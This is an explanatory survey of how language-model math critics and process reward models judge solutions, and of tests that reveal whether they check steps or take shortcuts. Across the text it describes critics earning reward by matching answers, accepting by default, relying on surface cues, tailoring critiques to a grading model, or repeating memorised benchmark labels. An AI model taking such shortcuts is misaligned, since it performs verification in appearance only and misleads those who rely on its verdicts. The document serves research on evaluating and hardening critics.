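# Tests that show whether a math critic checks the steps or takes a shortcut

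## Math critics, their training labels and the shortcuts open to them

A math critic is a language model that reads a worked solution to a math problem and judges whether it is correct. Many critics also identify the first error. Developers use critics to choose among candidate solutions, to provide rewards when training another model to solve problems, and to write feedback that a solver can use to revise its work. Such feedback is useful only if the critic has examined the reasoning. Yet many critics learn from labels that record only whether the final answer matches an answer key, and a model can often predict these labels without checking any step. A *shortcut* is a strategy for reaching the correct verdict without checking the steps. To detect shortcuts, researchers ask the critic to locate the first error, show it solutions with a correct answer but a flawed step, hide the final answer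 or cut the solution short, test it on problems it cannot solve, or read what it wrote.

The sum 16/64 + 1/4 is enough to show the difficulty. Its value is 1/2. Consider three solutions, each in three steps.

- Solution A divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 and gets 1/4. It adds 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/4, then reduces 2/4 to 1/2.
- Solution B strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4, and continues exactly as A does to 1/2. The cancellation works by luck. The same move turns 16/68 into 1/8, when its value is 4/17.
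- Solution C reduces 16/64 to 1/4 correctly, then adds tops and bottoms to get 2/8, and reduces 2/8 to 1/4.

### What a critic receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the critic receives a problem and a complete solution and either accepts or rejects the solution. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, write the critic as a function V(x, y) with value 0 or 1. They describe its behaviour by its true positive rate, the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its false positive rate, the share of incorrect solutions it accepts.

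A text critic writes out its reasoning before the verdict. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one that goes through the steps in order, writing for each step i a critique cᵢ and a judgement jᵢ, which is 1 if the step is valid and −1 if it is invalid. The critic stops at the first invalid step and returns that step's number, or −1 if every step passes. The right output is −1 for Solution A, 1 for Solution B and 2 for Solution C. This task is called *first-error location*, and the benchmark ProcessBench measures it. The critic in *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) returns its reasoning z, a verdict ĉ on the whole solution and suggestions f for repairing it. The critic in *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sees only a *prefix* (the problem and the first few steps of a solution) and judges the last step of that prefix.

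A process reward model (PRM) is a critic that scores each step of a solution. Given a problem q and steps x₁, x₂, …, it computes pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ), its estimate of the probability that step t is correct given the problem and the earlier steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) compares this with an outcome reward model (ORM), which computes a single number for the whole solution x, p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is correct.

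The two designs differ in their output layers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes verifiers that output a probability through a classification head from verifiers that write a critique in ordinary language. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, built scoring PRMs by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with two linear layers that output a score at the end of each step. A text critic can solve the whole problem in its critique before it reaches a verdict, and a reader can see that it has done so. A scoring PRM writes no text, so a tester has to infer its strategy from how its scores change when the solution changes.

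### Outcome labels, step labels and Monte Carlo step labels

An *outcome label* records only whether a solution's final answer is correct. Tang and colleagues write it as c = 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and c = 0 otherwise. A program can compute this label. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) had a solver write 16 solutions to each competition problem and labelled all of them with a rule-based comparison of answers. Solutions A and B get the label 1, and C gets 0. Solution B is known in the literature as a false positive of answer checking. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) treats such false positives as the main weakness of final-answer supervision, but says that the MATH dataset arguably exaggerates the problem.

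A *step label* records whether a given step is correct, or which step is the first wrong one. The label marks step 1 in B and step 2 in C. Reliable step labels have to come from people, and the work grows with the number of steps. Solutions in two common benchmarks average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). In PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels, annotators could also mark a step as neutral if it was not wrong but made no progress. Yang and colleagues count neutral steps as correct.

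Because annotation is expensive, many developers use *Monte Carlo step labels* instead. To label step t, a developer cuts the solution off after that step, has a language model finish it N times, and counts the m completions that reach the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues used N = 8. Their soft label is the fraction m/8, and their hard label marks the step correct if m is at least 1. They also tried stricter thresholds, but the PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. Yang and colleagues use a more demanding rule for wrong solutions. They label a step as the first wrong one if every completion fails from that step and from all later steps, while more than half succeed from each earlier step. They discard solutions that have no such step. Chen and colleagues compare two versions of the same step and count the altered version as wrong if at least 75% of completions from the original succeed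 and none from the altered version do.

Solution B passes under all of these rules. Its first step ends at the right value, 1/4, so nearly every completion will reach 1/2. Because a right answer can hide a bad step, Yang and colleagues keep a correct-answer solution only if more than half the completions from each of its steps succeed, but B meets this condition too. The result for Solution C is less certain. Most completions from 2/8 will go on to 1/4 and fail, as they should, but if just one in eight corrects the error, the hard label of Zhang and colleagues becomes "correct".

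Weak completers cause the opposite error, in which valid steps are labelled wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which still uses completions to check error location without human labels, reports that its base model failed in all 8 attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems, about 15%. On many of those problems, a completer of that strength would never reach the right answer, even after a valid first step, and would label that step wrong. Zhang and colleagues give a rough indication of how much noise this adds. From about 860,000 solutions, they kept only the roughly 40% where the Monte Carlo labels and a large language model's step-by-step judgement put the error in the same place. Some of the disagreement comes from the judging model's own mistakes.

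Monte Carlo labels are assigned to individual steps, but all of their information comes from final answers, so a critic trained on them is still learning from final answers. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods based on completions.

### What the reward leaves open

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes many critiques, each ending in a verdict, and training makes it more likely to write text like the critiques whose verdicts were rewarded. Shi and Jin give +1 when the verdict matches the outcome label and −1 when it does not. Tang and colleagues give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and in a later phase add a second reward if the critic's suggestions help a solver repair a wrong solution. Yang and colleagues also give 1 or 0, but their critic's verdict must identify the first wrong step by number, which is harder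 to get right by a shortcut.

With an outcome label c, a verdict ĉ and rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is the probability that ĉ = c, an expression that does not include the reasoning z. Two critics that return the same verdicts on the training solutions therefore earn the same reward, even if one verified every line and the other looked only at the last number. The second reward used by Tang and colleagues does depend on what the critic wrote, but a critic could also earn it by working out the answer and including it in its suggestions. They screened their initial training examples for such leaks.

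On some solutions, the reward even discourages step checking. Suppose a share q of the training solutions reach the right answer through a flawed step, and every wrong answer comes from some wrong step. A perfect step checker that rejects every flawed solution then gets an average reward of 1 − q, while a critic that always knows the right answer and compares it with the solution's answer gets 1. Solution B is one of the flawed solutions with a right answer. The step checker can avoid the loss by noting the flaw in its text and still returning "correct". The prompt in *Heimdall* instructs the model to judge whether the final answer is correct, so "correct" is the proper verdict on B, and a critic can reach it without reading step 1.

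*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that outcome rewards still teach step checking, because a critique that judges the steps accurately is more likely to end in the right verdict. The paper says this holds only if step validity determines the outcome and the outcome can't be predicted accurately without the written reasoning. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) similarly has no step labels, so it rewards the critique of the final answer and expects this to discourage false judgements of earlier steps.

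The argument holds for a critic that has no easier route to the verdict. Solution B fails the condition because an invalid step leads to a correct answer. Solution C meets it, but a critic can still reach the verdict by working out the sum instead of checking the solution. If it gets 1/2 and C ends with 1/4, it can infer that some step is wrong, but not which one.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of written proofs on expert scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the critic's predicted score and s is the expert's. These labels are better than outcome labels because experts had read the proofs, but the critic could still earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. They then trained a second model to grade the critiques and multiplied the reward by its grade. On held-out proofs, the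 average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Some of that rise may come from critiques tailored to the grading model, since its grade was part of the reward. The unchanged accuracy is more informative, because it shows that critics can score proofs equally well while writing critiques of different quality.

### Five strategies on the same sum

*Step checking* means verifying each step from the problem and the steps before it. A step checker accepts A, rejects B at step 1 and rejects C at step 2. In B, the equation 16/64 = 1/4 is true but the reason given for it is wrong, so a critic that confirms only the stated equalities will accept B. Shi and Jin observed that their trained critic checks forward, following the reasoning of each step, which catches the error in B. It also checks backward, testing whether a conclusion fits the known constraints,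 which does not catch the error.

A critic that uses *answer matching* solves the problem itself and compares final answers. If it solves the sum correctly, it accepts A and B and rejects C. If it also compares intermediate values, it can place the error in C at step 2, where its own working has 2/4 and C has 2/8, but it still accepts B, whose intermediate values are the same as A's. If the critic calculates 1/4 + 1/4 as 2/8, it accepts C and rejects A and B.

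Critics sometimes solve a problem when they should be checking a solution. Yang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to stop at the first wrong step, but it often carried on to the end of the solution and produced the correct answer. To prevent this, a grading prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) forbids the model from writing a fresh full solution, though it also tells the model to use an expected answer to find the error. Lu and colleagues provide broader but less direct evidence from 21 models. Models that solved more problems also tended to judge more accurately, but better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions that they or closely related models had written. Critics that only compare answers would produce this pattern, because a critic that repeats a mistake would reach the same wrong answer and accept the solution. Critics that check each step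 but miss the same mistake would also produce it, so the pattern doesn't show which method the models used.

*Reachability prediction* is the strategy of estimating whether the solution can still reach the right answer from the current step. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success. Monte Carlo labels bring this prediction into PRM training. On A, the predicted chance of success stays high throughout. It also stays high on B, because 1/4 is the value the next step needs. On C, it is high after step 1 and drops at step 2, unless the critic predicts that the solver will notice the slip. The critic therefore accepts A and B and rejects C, as with answer matching, but it needs no final answer to compare with and can work on a prefix.

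*Default acceptance* calls nearly every step or solution correct, so it accepts A, B and C. If a share p of the training solutions have a correct final answer, its average reward is p with rewards of 1 and 0, or 2p − 1 with rewards of +1 and −1. Tang and colleagues keep at most one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which holds p near one half, so this strategy does little better than guessing at random. It is still common in models that haven't been trained as critics. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained on final-answer rewards often judge proofs with obvious logical flaws to be valid.

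The last strategy is *reliance on surface cues*, features such as fluency, layout or length that correlate with correctness but do not establish it. If A, B and C are written in the same tidy style, a critic of this kind gives all three the same verdict, most likely acceptance. If C is instead written confidently and spaced well while A is written clumsily, the critic may accept C and reject A. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from outside mathematics, in which two OpenAI models compared advertisements limited to 100 characters. Both models preferred the same response as the human expert. The larger model, o3, checked the lengths and gave three of the expert's four reasons. The smaller, o3-mini, gave none of them, and instead credited the response for having the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading and praised its emojis.

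In mathematics the cues can be less visible. *EST-PRM* (2026) changed 4,687 solutions in ways that keep the correct label the same, then scored them with five public models. Some models, including Math-Shepherd, were sensitive mainly to a step's position, and others mainly to added steps. A critic can also use a problem's apparent difficulty as a cue. Shi and Jin removed problems with only correct or only incorrect solutions from their training data, because a critic could learn from them to be optimistic about easy problems and pessimistic about hard ones. Accuracy was lower when they kept those problems.

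Against the outcome labels of A, B and C, answer matching and reachability prediction are right on all three solutions. Step checking is right on two, no better than default acceptance. *Best-of-N* evaluation, for years the usual test of a PRM, has the same weakness. The critic picks one of N solutions, and the evaluator scores that solution's final answer. Zhang and colleagues, for example, draw eight solutions per problem and choose the one with the highest product of step scores. If A, B and C are the candidates, a critic that picks B gets full marks. Default acceptance rates all three equally and picks one at random, so it gets full marks two times in three. Zhang and colleagues point out that a PRM that rightly marks down solutions like B may even score lower as a result, since on a hard problem the flawed solution may be the only one with the right answer.

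Telling the strategies apart therefore requires tests on which they should give different results. The table shows the results to expect from a critic that always follows one strategy. Real critics may mix them, for instance by matching answers on problems they can solve and accepting by default on the rest.

**Predictions only: each cell follows from the definitions above, and none reports the result of a study.**

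| Strategy | Locating the first error | Right answer, flawed step (as in B) | Final answer hidden, or solution cut to a prefix | Problems the critic cannot solve | Reading the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step checking | Names the first wrong step; passes valid solutions | Rejects, at the flawed step | Little change for errors still in view | Some loss, but still finds errors that can be checked locally | Gives the real mistake and a valid reason |
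| Answer matching | Knows that an error exists; places it only where values depart from its own working | Accepts | Large loss, unless it can reconstruct the answer or compare intermediate values | Falls towards guessing; accepts wrong answers that it shares | A fresh solution and a comparison; vague or invented faults |
| Reachability prediction | Finds errors that ruin the answer; misses harmless or repairable ones | Accepts | Little change, since it needs only a prefix | Large loss; low scores even for valid steps | Remarks on progress towards the answer, with no proof that a step is invalid |
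| Default acceptance | Near perfect on valid solutions, near zero on flawed ones | Accepts | No change | No change | Restates the steps and approves them |
| Reliance on surface cues | Picks steps that look odd; the choice moves when the wording changes | Accepts if the solution looks tidy | Changes with the look of the edited text | Little change, or rejection because the problem looks hard | Comments on clarity, layout or length |

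## Locating the first wrong step

A critic that only accepts or rejects a solution will often be right by luck. Luck helps much less if the critic must also name the first wrong step, because a solution with eight steps allows nine answers (one of the steps, or no error). *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this task, and later papers on critics commonly report scores on it.

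### The task and its labels

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of these, 400 answer grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Another 1,000 each answer problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which reach competition and Olympiad level. Half of the solutions in each subset end in the right answer. The steps are numbered from 0, and the critic returns −1 if it finds no error.

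One problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution gives the period of the cosine, and step 1 subtracts 360° to get 208°. Step 2 uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos(−28°). The right-hand side of that identity equals −cos θ. Step 3 correctly rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, and step 4 gives the answer 28. The right answer is 152, and the label is 2, the number of the first wrong step. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, found the error by trying θ = 30°, where the two sides have opposite signs.

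The benchmark has no labels for the steps after the first error. If a solution has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the next steps may apply valid rules to the wrong value, and whether to call them correct is a matter of convention.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam for the job. They could mark a miscalculation, an invalid inference, a misused concept or a missing justification as an error. They hesitated on problems they were unsure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions but still told them to check each step. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same label. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution, and it discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation.

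Experts agreed much less often on where an error lies than on whether a solution is sound. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators were unanimous on 80.1% of the solutions labelled correct, but on only 47.8% of the flawed ones. For another 26.6% of the flawed ones, only three of five annotators chose the final label. A critic can therefore lose credit for an answer that an expert also gave. The discarded solutions probably included many of the hardest cases, which would make the benchmark somewhat easier than the original pool of solutions.

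### What the shortcuts score

Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names exactly the right step, and b the share of fully correct solutions for which it returns −1. The score on a subset is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

and the overall score is the average over the four subsets. As an example, Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, the collection of human step labels. On Omni-MATH it located the error in 29.8% of flawed solutions and passed 86.3% of correct ones, so its score is 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3) = 44.3. The ordinary average would be 58. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure, so a critic can't make up for missed errors by approving more of the correct solutions.

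A critic that accepts every solution by default has a = 0 and b = 100%, so it scores 0. Under plain accuracy it would get 48% on GSM8K, where 193 of the 400 solutions are fully correct. Some real models come close to this behavior. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 98.3% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 0.9% of the errors, for a score of 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite and reported an error in nearly every solution. It located 32.0% of the errors but passed only 0.8% of the correct solutions, for a score of 1.6.

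Answer matching does only slightly better. A critic that always has the right final answer and checks nothing else would pass every fully correct solution, so b = 100%. It would also accept flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and for the rest it would have to pick a step at random. On Omni-MATH, 500 of the 759 flawed solutions have a wrong answer, and a flawed solution has 8.6 steps on average, so a is roughly (500/759)/8.6, or 7.7%, and F1 is about 14. The same calculation gives about 31 on GSM8K and an average of about 21 over the four subsets. This critic would score 100% if it were graded only on whether its verdict matched the final answer.

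Random guessing is too weak a baseline because the errors cluster near the start. A large share fall in steps 0 to 3 in GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 in the two harder subsets. If a critic that always guessed an early step were right one time in four, its score on Omni-MATH would double to about 28. That is higher than the 23.8 scored by Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo step labels. Comparing each critic's score with that of the best fixed guess would show how much of the result comes from position alone, but Zheng and colleagues do not report a fixed-guess score.

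A critic can also apply answer matching to intermediate values, as with Solution C. In the cosine problem, the critic's own working might have cos 152° where the solution has cos(−28°), so it could find the error without judging the false identity. A good location score therefore rules out accepting solutions by default and comparing only final answers, but it does not rule out matching intermediate values.

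A critic that accepts every solution with a right final answer can locate at most 500 of the 759 errors in Omni-MATH, or 65.9%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini located 74.8%, about 568. At least 68 of those were in solutions with a right answer, so o1-mini must have done more than match answers.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The first results date from December 2024. The table shows the average score for several critics, along with the two components of the score on Omni-MATH, the hardest subset for most of these critics. All figures are percentages from Zheng and colleagues.

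| Critic | Average F1, four subsets | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed | Omni-MATH: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 28.2 | 90.5 | 43.0 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 21.0 |
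| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 14.2 | 73.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.7 | 0.9 | 98.3 | 1.8 |

The averages don't show how the models' mistakes differ. GPT-4o finds more errors than Llama-3.3-70B on Omni-MATH, but it also reports errors in about a third of the correct solutions, compared with fewer than a tenth for Llama.

Some of the ranking depends on how many answers each model gave. The open language models used a majority vote over eight answers, while GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once. QwQ-32B-Preview's average falls from 71.5 to 49.1 when it gives a single answer, choosing the most likely word each time, so the claim that it was competitive with GPT-4o holds only with the vote.

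Most of the public PRMs did poorly, especially on hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The cutoff between right and wrong steps had been chosen on GSM8K, but even the best cutoff for Omni-MATH gave only 23.1. Zheng and colleagues suspect the cause is the Monte Carlo step labels used to train several of these PRMs. The PRM trained on human step labels did much better, which fits this explanation. But the PRMs also differ in their base models, so the comparison is not controlled.

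Later PRMs closed part of the gap. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a ProcessBench score of 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and call it the state of the art, although o1-mini had already scored higher. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), FuturixAI researchers report 77.2 for their own model. The model returns a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether step k is correct, and writes no critique. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 72.2 on the same test. The language model underlying FuturixAI's scored 68.2 when the team read its verdict from its next-word probabilities, so the way a verdict is extracted from a model can change the score by nine points.

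ProcessBench still separates PRMs and small open models from one another, but strong critics have little room left to improve on it. By the end of 2024, o1-mini had scored 93.2 on GSM8K and 88.9 on MATH, and some of the remaining gap comes from disagreement among the annotators. The solutions also come from models of 2024 and earlier, and weaker models' mistakes tend to be easier to catch.

### Frontier proofs and the habit of accepting

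Pandit and colleagues made Hard2Verify to test critics on solutions written by current models. They took 80 problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. About four in five of the solutions (78.5%) respond to open-ended questions such as proofs, which have no short answer for a critic to match. The team puts the share in ProcessBench at 10.3%.

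Here every step has a human label. The 52 annotators spent over 500 hours labeling, with three rounds of review, and took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution. They graded as strictly as a contest jury would, marking a step wrong if it used a result without sufficient justification or built on an earlier wrong step. They marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as wrong.

Each critic did two tasks, and the table lists their results separately. In one it judged every step, and in the other it named the first wrong step and was scored as in ProcessBench.

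| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | First errors located | Correct solutions passed | F1 for location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 49.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 78.6 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 92.9 | 21.3 |
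| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 97.6 | 2.5 |

Critics lower in the table accept slightly more of the correct steps but catch far fewer of the wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B accepts about 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones, so its approval is almost no evidence that a step is correct. It accepts steps by default, despite a respectable-looking 58.0 on ProcessBench. The order of the critics also roughly matches how well they solve such problems.

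The strict grading makes the bias look larger in the step columns, because a critic that misses one early error will usually accept the steps built on it, and each of those counts as another miss. But the bias also appears when each solution counts only once. GPT-4.1 found any fault in just 20% of the flawed solutions, and Llama-3.3-70B in 16%.

Pandit and colleagues describe a case from the IMO 2023 shortlist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input, then treated it as true in general and matched the coefficients of two polynomials. This is like concluding that x² and x are the same polynomial because they agree at x = 1. The human annotators marked the step as wrong. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic, accepted it without mentioning the generalisation. Nothing in the step is miscalculated, so a critic that looks only for false calculations would miss the error. To catch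 it, a critic has to check whether the earlier steps are enough to support the claim.

The location scores are low partly because of how the critics were prompted. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no" as the location, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The team suggests that going through every step makes a critic examine the steps more closely, which helps only if it can judge them correctly. More reasoning before the verdict also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's score for judging steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over many quick attempts made almost no difference. Both results would be expected if the critics were checking steps and needed time for each, although a critic that used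 the time to solve the problem might also improve.

The paper's claim that PRMs are far worse than random guessing at locating errors relies on a baseline of 50, which suits a yes-or-no question. With about nine steps per solution, a random guess at the location would be right roughly one time in ten. The test is also small. The language models' published percentages fit 42 fully correct solutions and 158 flawed ones, so one correct solution moves the pass rate by 2.4 points. The PRM percentages do not fit those counts, which suggests the PRMs were tested on a different set of solutions.

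### Why PRMs approve plausible wrong steps

One possible explanation for default acceptance in PRMs is that most of the steps they are trained on are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong even if it contains many correct ones. PRMs usually learn from such data with a cross-entropy loss, which compares each step's score with its label separately. A PRM that gives a high score to any step that reads well is therefore right about three times in four. The paper's main example is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones on PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions with errors inserted by a language model.

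Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that continue the same prefix, one right and one wrong. If the PRM scores them r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores and falls as r⁺ − r⁻ grows. Existing labels gave about 26,000 pairs, and the team expanded the set to roughly 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. In a quadratic equation, for instance, the final root may be true but comes too early if the equation hasn't been simplified yet. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates clearly and moves on to pairs with closer scores.

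On PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. Acceptance of correct steps fell as well, from 95.4% to 87.3%.

The experiments support the explanation's claim about the loss better than its claim about the imbalance. When the team trained the same PRM with the ordinary loss on paired data, which has as many wrong steps as right ones, it still accepted about 67% of wrong steps. Balancing the later training data was evidently not enough, though it may have come too late to undo what the PRM had learned before. Not all PRMs lean toward accepting steps, either. In the team's own comparison, GenPRM-7B accepted only 52.3% of correct steps and caught 73.9% of wrong ones. GPT-4.1, a general language model prompted to act as a critic, accepts nearly everything on Hard2Verify, so the makeup of PRM training sets can't fully explain why critics accept wrong steps.

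PRISM did not make the PRM better overall at locating the first error. The abstract claims a higher F1 on both benchmarks, but the average on ProcessBench fell from 73.0 to 72.3 by the last stage of training. The results on MATH show why, if the column headed "TPR" gives the accuracy on flawed solutions, as its values suggest. The PRM located 72.6% of errors, up from 67.0%, but it passed only 82.0% of correct solutions, down from 91.1%, so the F1 stayed at about 77. The premature steps may have contributed to the extra false alarms, because they teach the PRM to mark down true statements.

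For some uses, it is still worth rejecting some right solutions in order to approve fewer wrong ones. One such case is when a critic approves or rejects each of N solutions, and a user picks one of those approved. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the critic approves every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones, then for large N the chance of picking a right solution approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α), where p is the share of sampled solutions that are right. If p and α are both one half, the limit is 2/3, however many solutions the user draws. A critic that rejects some right solutions but approves no wrong ones has no such limit, and the user only needs to draw more samples.

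### Checking a location without human labels

New solutions that a model writes during training have no human step labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes a check that needs only the final answers. The critic flags a step in a failed solution. A solver then tries to finish the problem from just before that step, and again from just after it. If the solution went wrong at that step, the solver should succeed less often when it starts after the step.

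The FuturixAI team ran this test on 800 failed answers to hard problems, all written by the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The same model made four attempts from each point. The team compared the step its critic chose with the step indicated by the underlying language model's next-word probabilities and with a step chosen at random.

| Step chosen by | Success from just before the step | Success from just after the step | Drop |
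|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.1% | 9.7% | −0.6 points |
| Underlying language model | 10.6% | 6.1% | 4.4 points |
| FuturixAI's critic | 13.3% | 6.9% | 6.4 points |

Success fell by about half across the step that FuturixAI's critic flagged, but did not fall across a random step. On the 668 answers in which both FuturixAI's critic and its underlying model flagged a step, the drop was 1.6 points larger for FuturixAI's critic, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.1. The flags clearly help locate where solutions fail. The advantage over the underlying model is less certain, because the interval almost reaches zero and the company was testing its own product.

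This doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the flagged steps are real errors. The figures are averages, and they would look much the same if many flags were right and the rest were misplaced. The random step is also a weak control. It often falls well after the first error, where the solver has little chance of success either before or after the step, so we shouldn't expect a drop. A stricter control would use the step next to the flagged one, or random steps with the same spread of positions as the flagged steps.

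The check also shares the weakness of Monte Carlo step labels. It tests whether a step makes the right answer harder to reach, so it would miss the cancelled sixes in 16/64. A critic could do very well on it by predicting only whether the right answer is still reachable, without checking whether any step is valid. The check is useful for catching critics that flag steps at random or by habit. It may be the only practical one for newly written solutions, but it can't replace human labels as evidence that a critic checks the steps.

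### Step boundaries and exposed test items

To test whether a critic can locate the first error, the solution must first be divided into steps. The models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions used line breaks inconsistently, some after every short line and others hardly at all. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed the breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. It changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team removed any solution whose final answer changed. The boundaries still affect the score. Longer steps leave fewer places to choose from, which helps a critic that guesses. With shorter steps, a critic may describe the right mistake but name the line next to it, and so get no more credit than one that noticed nothing. A critic can also get credit for naming the right step for the wrong reason.

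The problem is worse for reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before they answer. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 such solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). Labelling single steps was impractical because there were so many and some did little on their own, so the team had GPT-4 group them into about 16 sections per solution. Human annotators then marked every section that contained an error. The best critic at the time, GPT-4-turbo, reached an F1 of only 40.8, and o1-preview did worse than the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Marking every error suits these solutions better than marking only the first, because a reasoning model may make a mistake, notice it and go back, and then the first wrong step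 doesn't affect the final result.

Critics may also have seen the test items in training. The problems in ProcessBench come from public test sets with published answers, and the benchmark, including its labels, has been online since December 2024. A critic that remembers a problem's answer can judge a solution's final answer without solving the problem, and one that remembers the label can repeat it without doing any math. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM, they removed every PRM800K example that shared a problem with the benchmark, but other developers may not have done the same.

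Hard2Verify was designed partly to reduce this risk. It does so by using recent problems and open-ended questions, for which a remembered answer is of little use. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Earlier exposure to ProcessBench could explain the fall, but so could Hard2Verify's harder problems, stronger solvers or stricter grading. Hard2Verify's protection will not last, because its solutions and labels are now public too. A fairer test of exposure would compare a critic's scores on the old set and a new set of equal difficulty, with new problems of the same kind and new solutions by the same models.

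## Solutions with a right answer and flawed steps

A critic can be good at locating errors but look for them only when the final answer is wrong. This shortcut does no harm on most solutions, because a wrong answer means that some step is wrong, and a solution with no wrong step ends in the right answer. It fails only on a *right-answer, flawed-step solution*, such as Solution B, which strikes out the sixes in 16/64 and still arrives at 1/2. A perfect step checker rejects such a solution and a perfect answer matcher accepts it, but the two return the same verdict on every other kind.

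Reachability prediction and default acceptance also lead a critic to accept B. Accepting such solutions therefore shows that a critic missed the flaw, but not which shortcut it took. Rejecting them is better evidence that the critic checks the steps, as long as it also accepts fully correct solutions, since a critic that rejected everything would reject every flawed solution too.

### How often right answers rest on flawed steps

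ProcessBench includes 1,700 solutions with a right final answer, and its annotators found a flawed step in 521 of them. The share with a flawed step rises with problem difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH to 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues saw this rise for all the models that wrote the solutions, and no model stood out as especially prone to such flaws. The true shares may be higher, because the team discarded solutions on which annotators didn't agree, and those were probably flawed more often than the rest.

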